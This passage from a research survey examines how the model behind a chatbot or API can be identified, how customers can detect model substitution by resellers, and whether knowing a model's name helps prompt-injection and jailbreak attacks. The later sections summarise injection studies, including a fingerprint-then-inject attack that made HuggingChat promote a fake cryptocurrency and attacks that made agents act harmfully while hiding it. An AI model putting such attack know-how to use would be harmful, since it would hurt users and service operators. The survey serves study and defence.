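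An attacker who prepares thoroughly could therefore get much of AdaptPrint's accuracy from ZeroPrint. But at ZeroPrint's default of 200 calls per profile, profiling 27 candidates under 17 prompts would take 91,800 calls. AdaptPrint sends about 400 queries to the candidates for each target, at an average total cost of $0.044. It has to repeat these queries for every new target, whereas a library of ZeroPrint profiles can be reused.

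The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLMmap. Li and colleagues were testing their own method, and only six of their 18 configurations came from the LLMmap study. Another ten were service prompts from public GitHub collections, on average more than eight times as long as those six. Pasquini and colleagues trained LLMmap on many different configurations, so using it with a library built from one prompt is far from what they intended. The 57.4% figure is fairer, but still well below 95.3%.

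Even without its more elaborate steps, AdaptPrint's direct comparison reached 61.6%, above ZeroPrint's result with the general library. The number of requests also made a large difference, since a single opening request gave between 56.0% and 65.7%, depending on the request. Li and colleagues name the quality of the questions as one of the method's main limits. Another is that a service may route queries to different models. AdaptPrint needs only two consecutive queries on one topic for each comparison, so the same model is more likely to answer both.

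### Questions that never reach the model

Many services use a guardrail to screen prompts before they reach the model. Li and colleagues ran each method's questions through three guardrails. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged three of LLMmap's eight questions as prompt injections, and a guardrail from OpenAI flagged four as attempts to bypass the model's safety rules. Neither flagged any of ZeroPrint's or AdaptPrint's questions.

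A filter for off-topic questions was a much bigger obstacle. It was set up separately for each of the 18 services and rejected 133 of LLMmap's 144 questions and 112 of ZeroPrint's 180, but only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54.

Suppose a shop's customer-service bot has a filter like this, and someone asks it whether climate change is real. The filter returns a stock sentence about sticking to orders and deliveries, which is the same whichever model the shop uses and so reveals nothing about the model. (If the model itself declines because its system prompt restricts it to shopping, its wording can still be a clue.) At the rate Li and colleagues measured, fewer than one of LLMmap's eight questions would reach the model on average. The accuracy test appears to have run without these filters, so LLMmap would presumably score below 36.6% on services that use them. A burst of rejected questions could also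 alert the operator, while a question about espresso machines looks like any other customer's.

Li and colleagues also tried AdaptPrint on one public service, a Python assistant on the chatbot platform Poe. The assistant's model is disclosed as GPT-4o-mini, and AdaptPrint identified it correctly from two queries. This is weak evidence about commercial bots in general, because it is a single success on a service with few topic restrictions.

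### Comparing changes instead of answers

*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ZeroPrint, a method designed to detect unauthorized copies of a model by comparing how outputs change when one word of a request changes. Two unrelated models may look related because they complete a simple piece of code in almost the same way, but their outputs are less likely to change in the same way than those of a model and its copy should be.

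Their theoretical argument starts from one artificial neuron, which turns an input $x$ into an output $y = f(wx+k)$, where $w$ and $k$ are learned numbers and $f$ is a curve. The slope of the output is

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = w\, f'(wx+k).$$

The output depends on $w$ only through the curve, which can flatten out differences between values of $w$, but the slope is also multiplied by $w$ directly. Shao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the slope contains more than four times as much statistical information about $w$ as the output does. The proof explains why the idea might work on a language model but doesn't show that it does, because a language model combines a vast number of neurons and then picks words partly at random.

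For a whole model, the counterpart of the slope is a matrix called the Jacobian, which describes how each part of the output responds to each part of the input. ZeroPrint can't calculate it without the model's weights, so it estimates it from queries. It starts with two unfinished pieces of code and makes four variants of each by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. It sends each of these ten requests 20 times, converts requests and replies into lists of 768 numbers, and averages the lists for the repeated replies. For variant $j$, let $\Delta x_j$ be the change in the request and $\Delta y_j$ the change in the average reply. The estimate is

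$$J = \arg\min_J \sum_j \lVert \Delta y_j - J\,\Delta x_j \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert J \rVert^2.$$

The sum makes $J$ fit the observed changes. The last term keeps the entries of $J$ small, which is necessary because four variants are far too few to determine all 589,824 of them. ZeroPrint averages the matrices from the two pieces of code and measures how strongly the average correlates with the matrix of the suspected original.

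Shao and colleagues chose code because models not trained to follow instructions can still complete it, and because code completions vary less than prose. Topic filters reject so many of ZeroPrint's questions because the questions involve code.

### A shared benchmark

*SoK* (2025), a survey of fingerprinting methods, introduced LeaFBench, a benchmark that tests different methods on the same models. It expands seven open models into 149 variants. Some variants are made by fine-tuning (further training), quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), merging the weights of several models, or distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). The rest differ only in deployment settings. The benchmark pairs each variant with each of 13 possible source models, and the method must classify whether the variant derives from that source. The benchmark is independent of LLMmap,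 but four of ZeroPrint's six authors also worked on LeaFBench.

The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. A more useful measure for anyone considering an accusation is the share of related pairs a method detects while wrongly flagging at most 1% of unrelated pairs.

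In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) reran ZeroPrint on the benchmark and got nearly the same AUC as its developers but a lower detection rate. Their own method, SetPrint, also compares changes in the models' responses, but it causes them with typing errors and does not estimate a matrix. It subtracts each model's average change, then checks whether the two models react alike to the same typing error. When Han and colleagues shuffled the changes so that the two models' reactions were no longer matched by typing error, the AUC fell to 0.494.

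| Method | What it needs from the suspect model | AUC | Related pairs detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| SetPrint | Text | 0.776 | 40.3% |
| ZeroPrint, its developers' test | Text | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| ZeroPrint, Han and colleagues' rerun | Text | 0.721 | 32.0% |
| TRAP | Text | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| LLMmap | Text | 0.632 | 25.3% |

Even the best text-only result is too weak to support an accusation by itself. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 services, 50 of which run a copy of the auditor's model. SetPrint would find about 20 of these copies and wrongly flag about 10 other services, so about one accusation in three would be false.

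Changes to a model's weights hurt identification more than changes to its deployment settings. *SoK* reports that LLMmap's AUC was between 0.650 and 0.696 across different system prompts, sampling settings and retrieval, but 0.535 for fine-tuned models and 0.515 for distilled ones. LLMmap also did worse when the source model had not been trained to follow instructions. With Google's Gemma-2-2B as the source, it scored 0.810 for the instruction-trained version and 0.257 for the base version, which is worse than guessing. Chatbots rarely run on base models, so the overall figure understates how well LLMmap identifies the models behind them.

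Using 14 variants of each piece of code instead of four raised ZeroPrint's AUC to 0.778, about the same as SetPrint's, but took three times as many calls.

### What an identification can establish

A model's family is the easiest thing to identify. AdaptPrint scored 87.0% in a test with 12 candidates, each from a different company, so the score measures how often it named the right company.

The 80.6% figure is better evidence about identifying exact versions, because the 27 candidates included close relatives such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. The right model was among AdaptPrint's top five candidates 92.1% of the time. An attacker can prepare an attack for each of the five, but anyone making a license claim must identify a single model.

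Exact identification can be much more reliable when the reference answers come from the same settings as the service. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tried to identify a model together with its settings, so that regulators could check whether a service still runs the configuration they audited. They ask the model for a random sequence made up of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Models are bad at producing random sequences, and the flaws vary with the model, the system prompt and the sampling settings. A classifier looks for these flaws using tests that cryptographers apply to random number generators.

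With 32 queries, FLIPS picked the right one of 237 configurations 76.6% of the time. LLMmap, which is designed to ignore settings such as the system prompt and quantization, reached at most 33.4% even after retraining. In most of its errors, FLIPS confused one system prompt or quantization level with another. It got the underlying model, one of 25, wrong only 1% as often as random guessing would. But every configuration in this test was already in FLIPS's database, and an attacker can't add a configuration whose system prompt is secret.

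Tracing a fine-tuned model to its parent is harder. Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for reasoning about code and mathematics and one for medicine, each at six sampling settings. AdaptPrint ranked the parent first in 8 of the 12 cases and in the top five in 11. These results are encouraging, but they come from only two models with the same parent.

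*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) reports a broader test, in which each method had to pick the direct parent of each of 22 derived models from 19 candidates. LLMmap identified 5 of the 22 parents and ZeroPrint identified 7. The paper's own method, BReF, identified all 22. BReF makes small edits to multiple-choice questions, such as adding a space, and compares how the probabilities that a model assigns to the answers A, B, C and D shift. It therefore needs access to those probabilities, but chat services usually show only text. It also needs 13,594 inputs per model.

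BReF's perfect score also depends on comparing models on only the 25 or so questions to which both react most strongly. It found 19 parents with 100 questions and about 18 on average with 25 random ones, even though those random questions separated direct parents from models of other families almost perfectly (AUC 0.98). A method can therefore recognize families very well and still pick the wrong family member as the parent.

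Identification is easier for someone who already suspects a particular base model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes LLMPrint, which optimizes prompts for one known base model and checks whether a suspect model responds to them in the same way. Using only text output, it detected 94.4% of the further-trained versions of Llama-3-8B and 88.3% of those of Mistral-7B, with no false alarms. It also detected 64 of 70 models made by merging Llama-3-8B with others. LLMPrint's developers ran these tests themselves, on two base models. TRAP, which also builds its prompts for one particular model, did much worse on LeaFBench's wider range of variants.

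The hardest part is establishing that the right model is not among the candidates. AdaptPrint names no model when its top two candidates have nearly equal scores. It uses the gap between the scores because the scores themselves vary too much from one service to another. Requiring a larger gap rejects more cases where the right model is missing, but also more correct identifications.

Results are poor for exact configurations. When Richardeau and colleagues left 10% of their configurations out of the database, FLIPS flagged 41.1% of the test samples from the missing ones as unknown, and only 22.9% of its flags were right. For 90.9% of the samples from missing configurations, the closest match in the database differed in just one respect, such as the system prompt. When the missing configurations differed from every known one in at least two respects, the AUC for detecting them rose from 0.69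 to 0.85. A new model is therefore probably easier to detect than a familiar model with a new system prompt.

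## Can customers check that an API serves the model it advertises?

Many customers use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive text. The company that runs the API may be the model's developer, a cloud provider that hosts a public model, or a reseller (often called a gateway or relay) that forwards requests to someone else. The customer pays for a named model, and the company can save money by answering with a cheaper one.

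To audit an API, a customer tests whether its answers are statistically consistent with those of the advertised model. This doesn't require identifying the model actually being served, so the customer needs a trustworthy sample of the genuine model's answers but no list of possible substitutes. If the model is open, as Llama is, anyone with suitable hardware can produce that sample from the published weights, but for a closed model it has to come from the developer's own API.

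Statisticians treat this check as a hypothesis test. The test starts from the assumption that the API serves the advertised model, and rejects it only if that model would rarely give such answers. The customer decides in advance how often the test may flag an API that does serve the advertised model (the false-alarm rate). How often the test catches a substitute (its power) depends on the number of requests and on how much the substitute differs from the advertised model.

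### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model, and then measure how far apart the two sets of answers are. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')],$$

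where $P$ is the distribution of reference answers to a prompt, $Q$ is the distribution of the API's answers, and $k$ measures the similarity of two answers. The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets. If the sets come from the same model, the terms cancel. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple $k$ that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word).

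Suppose each answer is a single word, and the reference model answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the API gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two API answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches an API answer with probability 0.5. The discrepancy is $0.68 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.18$.

Even samples from the same model differ a little by chance, so the test needs a threshold. One way to set it is to pool the two sets, split them at random many times, and recalculate the discrepancy for each split. The test flags the API if the real discrepancy is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%.

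With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five open models. It also detected further training more than half the time, even after only 42 small updates to the model.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by one provider. They flagged 11 as differing from Meta's weights, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

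The test accepted only two versions as genuine, Meta's weights at full precision and at 16-bit precision, so any other change to how a provider ran the model could count as a difference. The result therefore did not show that the five providers behind the 11 flagged endpoints had swapped models. The services tested have since changed.

### Substitutions that are hard to detect

Providers can substitute a model in ways that defeat simpler checks. A quantized copy has the same name, training and style as the original. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that classifiers trained on writing style do not detect such copies, and that asking for the model's name reveals neither its size nor its precision. A provider can also send only a random share of requests to another model, which barely changes an average benchmark score.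 A provider that recognizes test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute, and both public benchmarks and a single prompt repeated ten times are easy to recognize.

Zhu and colleagues designed their test to avoid recognizable patterns, so it sends the API ordinary user requests and sends each one only once. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model, then ranks the API's answer among them by how predictable its words are under that model. If the API serves the advertised model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the ranks should spread out evenly over many prompts. In their experiments, this test had more statistical power than the maximum mean discrepancy test to detect quantization, hidden system prompts, further training and full replacement of the model.

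Random mixing creates a problem that no choice of prompts can solve. If a provider diverts 5% of requests to another model, the probability that 50 requests include no diverted one is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077.$$

If a provider diverts a random 5% of requests to a substitute model, an audit of 50 requests has about an 8% chance of receiving only genuine answers, in which case even a perfect test would find nothing. An auditor needs 59 requests to get at least one diverted answer with 95% probability, or about 300 if the provider diverts only 1%. In practice, a single diverted answer rarely proves anything. If only half of the substitute's answers are recognizable, the chance that 50 requests return no recognizable one rises to 28% at the 5% diversion rate.

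Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, derive the same relationship for their audit, IRIS, in which the number of requests needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the diverted share. IRIS asks for random numbers or strings and counts the answers that are unusual for the genuine model. It can then estimate the diverted share as

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{f - a}{q - a},$$

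where $f$ is the share of unusual answers from the service, $a$ is the share from the genuine model and $q$ is the share from the substitute. If these are 23%, 5% and 65%, the estimate is $0.18/0.60$, or 30%. The auditor must have profiled the right substitute to know $q$. When 30% of requests went to another model, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, though only for pairs of models that it could separate well enough in advance.

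### Counting the answers that do not fit

Testing is also harder because honest providers run the same model in different ways. They choose their own temperature (which controls how random the output is), add default system prompts, or penalize repeated words, usually without documenting it. A strict test flags these providers, but loosening the threshold enough to accept them may let real substitution go undetected.

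The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates changes that affect all of an API's answers from oddities in a few of them. It needs the advertised model's weights and one answer to each of about 200 ordinary prompts.

It starts by measuring how surprising each answer is to the advertised model. The model reads the answer one token at a time and gives a probability for each token that actually came next. The token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a token with a probability of 50% scores 0.69 and one with a probability of 1% scores 4.6. Some passages are naturally less predictable than others, so the test subtracts the surprisal that the model itself would expect at that point. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the score is

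$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, $H_t$ is its expected value, $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance, and $T$ is the temperature. If the expected total surprisal under the model is 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and the actual total is 115, $z$ is 3.5.

The auditor then finds the temperature that brings the sum of the whole batch's scores as close to zero as possible. If an honest provider uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, all its answers will tend to contain less likely words, and raising $T$ in the formula corrects them together. But if another model wrote 20 of the 200 answers, raising $T$ enough to make those 20 look normal would make the other 180 look too predictable. The fitted temperature therefore moves only a little, from 0.50 to 0.57 in one experiment with 10% substitution,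 and many of the substitute's answers remain outliers.

Finally, the test counts the answers with $z$ above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, 200 answers from the genuine model would include about 0.3 of these on average. Legitimate settings such as repetition penalties can produce more, so Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that batches from the genuine model exceed at most 5% of the time. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold, which was between 5 and 8 outliers in 200 answers.

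They tried the test on 26 ordinary endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, with both short answers and answers of up to 400 tokens. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. They could not inspect the servers, so they assumed the endpoints served the models as advertised, based on documentation and a short check of their settings. To measure the test's power, they mixed real answers from other models into batches from the genuine model. The table gives the power for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests.

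| Substitute | Short answers, 10% diverted | Long answers, 5% diverted | Long answers, 10% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 19% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 74% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 69% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 94% | 100% |

Across both advertised models, the median power at 10% diversion was 99%. Longer answers usually make detection easier because small differences accumulate. If each of a substitute's tokens is slightly more surprising than expected, the total excess grows in proportion to the answer's length, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length.

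The main exception is the previous version of Qwen served by its developer. With long answers, the test almost never detected it, even when 25% of requests were diverted to it or when the test used 400 requests. The same version was much easier to detect when an outside provider served it, so a model's settings can affect detection as much as its identity. An earlier release is also a natural choice for a provider that wants to cut corners unnoticed.

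Low diversion rates are hard to detect even when the substitute model is obvious. If a service diverts 5% of requests, an audit of 200 requests will contain ten diverted answers on average, and the short-answer test for Qwen needs at least eight outliers to flag a service. Even if every diverted answer were an outlier, about one audit in five would contain fewer than eight diverted answers.

The published power tests also cover diversion of no more than 25% of requests. If a provider replaced the model for every request, all the answers would shift together, and the temperature adjustment could hide part of the change. A customer who suspects full replacement should therefore also run another kind of test.

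Mei and colleagues recalibrated the two older tests to allow for the same range of honest settings. With short answers, 200 requests and 10% diversion, neither the discrepancy test nor the rank test detected anything. The discrepancy test had only two answers per prompt in this comparison, but it also failed in a separate check with ten. The earlier results came from tests calibrated to a much narrower range of honest settings, so they are consistent with these failures.

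### Closed models and silent changes

API-TAIL can't audit GPT-6 or Claude for a customer, because their weights are secret. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the developer's official API as the reference. The method looks for questions about obscure numerical facts that the genuine model answers consistently, correctly or not. For example, the genuine model might always give the same wrong year for the opening of a minor bridge, while other models give different years.

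The auditor first measures how often the genuine model disagrees with its own stored answers, then sets a cautious upper limit for that rate. If the limit is 15% and a reseller's answers differ from the stored answers on 30 of 100 questions, the probability that the genuine model would produce that many differences is below one in a thousand.

Fang and colleagues tested 155 substitutions among 16 commercial models and detected all of them. They excluded cases where the substitute was in a higher price tier than the advertised model. They had no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model, or in 30 more with altered settings. These 46 trials are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate, since a test with a 5% rate would produce no false alarms in 46 trials about 9% of the time. In simulations that randomly sent 15% of requests to another model, the method detected the substitution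 95% of the time. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the reference answers.

A customer can also compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues propose this for detecting silent changes, in which a provider alters a model without changing its name. The method works for closed models, but it can't show whether the API was serving the advertised model when the earlier answers were collected. Frequent checks need a stricter threshold, because a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag an unchanged service two or three times a year.

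Some APIs return a label called a system fingerprint, which typically changes when the provider changes the underlying model. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, recorded these labels during 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o. OpenAI's own API returned one label throughout, while one gateway returned four, which suggests that the underlying model changed. However, the label is weak evidence of a gateway's honesty because the gateway could rewrite it before passing it on.

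### What a failed test proves

A failed test shows that the service's answers differ from the reference, but not why. When Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare providers of the same model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to differences in quantization and in the low-level code that runs the model. API-TAIL flagged one provider, which discloses that it adds its own system prompt, in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. API-TAIL's false-alarm rates for five Gemma endpoints with 4-bit weights ranged from 2.3% to 52.5% on long answers.

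Whether quantization is fraud depends on what the provider promised. A customer who pays for full precision has a complaint, while one who pays for "Gemma" at a discount may not. An audit can also go wrong if the developer changes the official model after the auditor has stored its answers. Auditors can help rule this out by querying the official model again at the time of the audit.

Tests of resellers have produced the most suspicious results. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models in regions where the developers do not offer it. They identified 17, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They ran LLMmap on eight models from each of three services, and 11 of the 24 endpoints did not match the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

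The individual mismatches are less clear than the total suggests. Four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a wish to save money would not easily explain. The two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A 9-billion-parameter model should do far worse, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 3.3% of the same problems. LLMmap may have been wrong, or the services may have answered different requests with different models. LLMmap was right 96% of the time in a controlled check with known models, but that check covered only six endpoints. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a claim about the model but does not prove it or establish the operator's intent.

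A service can also pass the test and still deliver a much worse product. All three services' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced.

Other audits also found large differences between resellers. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, mostly ones sold as expensive closed models. Lin and colleagues tested ten gateways with a classifier that recognized 97% of answers from the official GPT-5. For gateways that sold GPT-5, it recognized between 13% and 97% of answers. They also found that one gateway charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than it should have, based on its own published prices and reported usage. This problem is much easier to prove because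 a customer can check it with arithmetic.

There is little direct evidence of how providers respond to such findings. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the shadow APIs, because a warning could have changed their behavior. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the study appeared, for unknown reasons. Some other resellers now display badges saying that their models have passed verification, but a badge has little value if the provider can change models afterward. Independent websites also offer automated checks.

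Disclosure has improved in at least one part of the market. In 2024 Gao and colleagues found that only two of nine providers disclosed optimizations that could change a model's output. Mei and colleagues list 37 endpoints from the marketplace OpenRouter, 27 of which have a stated weight precision. Knowing the precision lets an auditor compare a service with the version its provider claims to run.

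### Proof from the hardware

Trusted hardware could replace much of this statistical inference. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. The processor computes a short digest of the software and model weights it has loaded, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can compare this digest with that of the published model. If the protected area also signs each answer, the customer can check every answer instead of a sample, so diverting 1% of requests is as easy to detect as diverting all of them.

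The main obstacle is that the provider has to adopt the system, and a dishonest provider has no reason to. For a closed model, the developer would have to publish a digest and run the model on such hardware, since a reseller never has the weights. Customers would also have to trust the manufacturer and the security of its chips. Cryptographic proofs don't require that trust, but they have been far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition network.

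## Does knowing the model reveal how vulnerable it is?

An attacker can estimate how vulnerable a service is by identifying its model and inferring which attacks should work, or by trying attacks on the service directly. Direct testing measures the whole deployment, including filters and instructions that the model's name doesn't reveal, but each failed attempt gives the operator a chance to notice. Identification may take only a few harmless-looking questions, but it helps only if models with the same name behave alike under attack.

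### The case for identifying the model first

Pasquini and colleagues argue that identification lets an attacker do most of the work elsewhere. If the hidden model is open, the attacker can download a copy and use its weights to optimize an attack. If it is a commercial model such as GPT-4o, the attacker can study it through the developer's own API. Either way, the operator of the target sees only the identifying questions and the finished attack. (The developer can still monitor its own API, so for commercial models this shifts the risk of detection more than it removes it.)

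*Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, points out that a website could also identify a visitor's model and show a prompt injection only to visitors running the model the injection was designed for. An auditor who visited with a different model would see a page without the injection.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the whole attack once, from fingerprinting to injection, on their own machines. They targeted HuggingChat, an open-source chat application that can search the web, running Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct with a randomly chosen system prompt. LLMmap ranked the right model first. They then optimized a prompt injection on a local copy of that model and placed it in a simulated web page. When the application retrieved the page, its answer promoted a made-up cryptocurrency, as they had intended.

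The demonstration shows that the steps can work together, but not how much identifying the model helped, because Pasquini and colleagues didn't try an untailored injection on the same application. The demonstration also covered only one case, with one small open model.

### How much models differ

Susceptibility varies a lot between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents through the emails, files and web pages the agents read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Success rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

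Model family mattered more than general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. The version also mattered. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker who knows only that a service runs a Gemini model can't tell which rate applies.

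The contest also showed that attackers don't need to know a model's name. The organizers hid the names from the participants, who still beat every model. But the participants had advantages that real attackers often lack, such as seeing the agent's conversation in advance.

The success rate of attacks on a model in one test is a poor guide to the rate in another. In the contest, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 1.0% of the time. In *ClawSafety* (2026), which tested agents in several professional settings, attacks on the later Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested.

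Which model is more vulnerable can depend on the attacker's method. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested injections in web pages against seven agents. Fixed injections succeeded 0.5% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 2.1% against Claude Sonnet 5. When the attacker could revise each injection after seeing the agent's response, the rates rose to 65.2% for GPT-5.5 and 30.7% for Sonnet 5.

### Which attacks transfer between models

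Identifying a model is useful only if some attacks work better on some models than on others. Studies of transfer, in which researchers develop an attack on one model and try it on another, have produced very different results. The table includes two studies of prompt injection, *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) and *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), and one of jailbreaks, *JailBound* (2026). A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The first row comes from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026).

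| Study | Where the attack came from | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues | Optimized with the weights of Qwen3-4B | 22–36% on larger Qwen models, under 8% on four models from other companies |
| *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection* | Optimized with a model's weights | 5.6% on Llama 3.1, down from 58.6% |
| *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection* | The study's own method, designed for transfer | 44.4% on Llama 3.1, down from 71.6% |
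| *JailBound* | Optimized on Qwen2.5-14B | 21–44% on five models from other companies |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Contest attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| *It's a TRAP!* | Injections that had beaten GPT-5 | 82.5% on average |

The studies measure success differently, so small gaps between rows mean little. The large gaps depend mostly on how the attack was made. Attacks optimized using a model's weights tend to be near-gibberish strings that exploit quirks of that model or closely related ones. Attacks in ordinary language, such as a false claim of authority, exploit all these models' shared tendency to follow instructions. In the contest, 63 nearly identical ordinary-language attacks worked across 9 models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

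Transfer is also lopsided. Of the contest attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against the most resistant model available and use it on an unidentified one. Such attacks are expensive to find, since contestants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Opus. The model's name could save that effort by showing that an easier attack will do. (Contestants may also have reused ideas that had worked on other models, which would make transfer look better than it is.)

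Hofer and colleagues also found that, on Qwen3-4B, attacks optimized with the model's weights succeeded about 24% of the time. A method in which another language model rewrote the attack after seeing the target's responses succeeded about 45% of the time and took less computing time. This weakens the argument that open models are especially exposed because attackers can download them, and strengthens the argument that commercial models are exposed too, since anyone with an API account can use the second method.

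Some attacks depend on the harness as much as on the model. *QueryIPI* (2025), a study of coding agents, reports that one attack on GitHub Copilot fell from 85% success to nearly zero when the researchers changed the underlying model. It attributes the drop to Copilot's unusual format for tool descriptions and the original model's particular way of interpreting that format.

### What knowing the model adds

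The most direct test compares attackers who differ only in whether they know the model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) makes this comparison using records of 1,342 agent runs involving five models. The agents had loaded skill files (task instructions) containing a hidden malicious instruction. Each attacker used half of the runs to choose from published attack templates only, and the choice was scored on the other half.

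| Attacker | Success |
|---|---|
| Uses one fixed template | 70.3% |
| Chooses one template for all five models | 70.2% |
| Knows the model and chooses a template for each | 80.6% |

Most of the ten-point gain came from GPT-5.4-mini, where success rose from 53.9% to 95.7%. On GPT-4o the tailored choice did slightly worse than the fixed template. The runs with different templates also did not all take place under the same conditions. When Bhatti and Vaddina matched the runs more closely, the gain shrank to 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 8.2. Knowing the model may therefore have added nothing to the success rate.

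The choice of template had a clearer effect on detection. GPT-5.4 remarked on the malicious instruction 22.6% of the time, but 3.0% of the time with the template chosen for it. The other four models showed no such change.

An average success rate can mislead an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every template tried on it except one, which succeeded in 98.8% of 80 runs. Knowing the model's name would have helped an attacker who was about to use a different template. But the successful template was also the most successful overall, so an attacker who started with the template with the best overall record would have used it anyway.

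*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler experiment that varied how an injection addressed a simulated banking agent running GPT-4o. The injection succeeded 12.7% of the time with no model name, 14.3% with the right name and 11.1% with a wrong one. Using the customer's real name raised success to 15.8%. These differences are small and come from a single model. The experiment also tested only the use of the name in the text, not an attack designed around the model's weaknesses.

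Direct testing made a much bigger difference. In *BrowseSafe++*, fixed injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts per task and revise the injection after each failure, the success rate rose to between 30.7% and 95.4%. The attacker needed to see how the agent responded but didn't need to know its name. On 28% of the tasks, the attacker succeeded against all seven agents.

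Identifying the model could still help an attacker, because 64 attempts against a live service may set off alarms, and an attacker who knows the model can make them against a replica instead. How much of the gain would carry over depends on how closely the replica matches the rest of the real service.

### What the name leaves out

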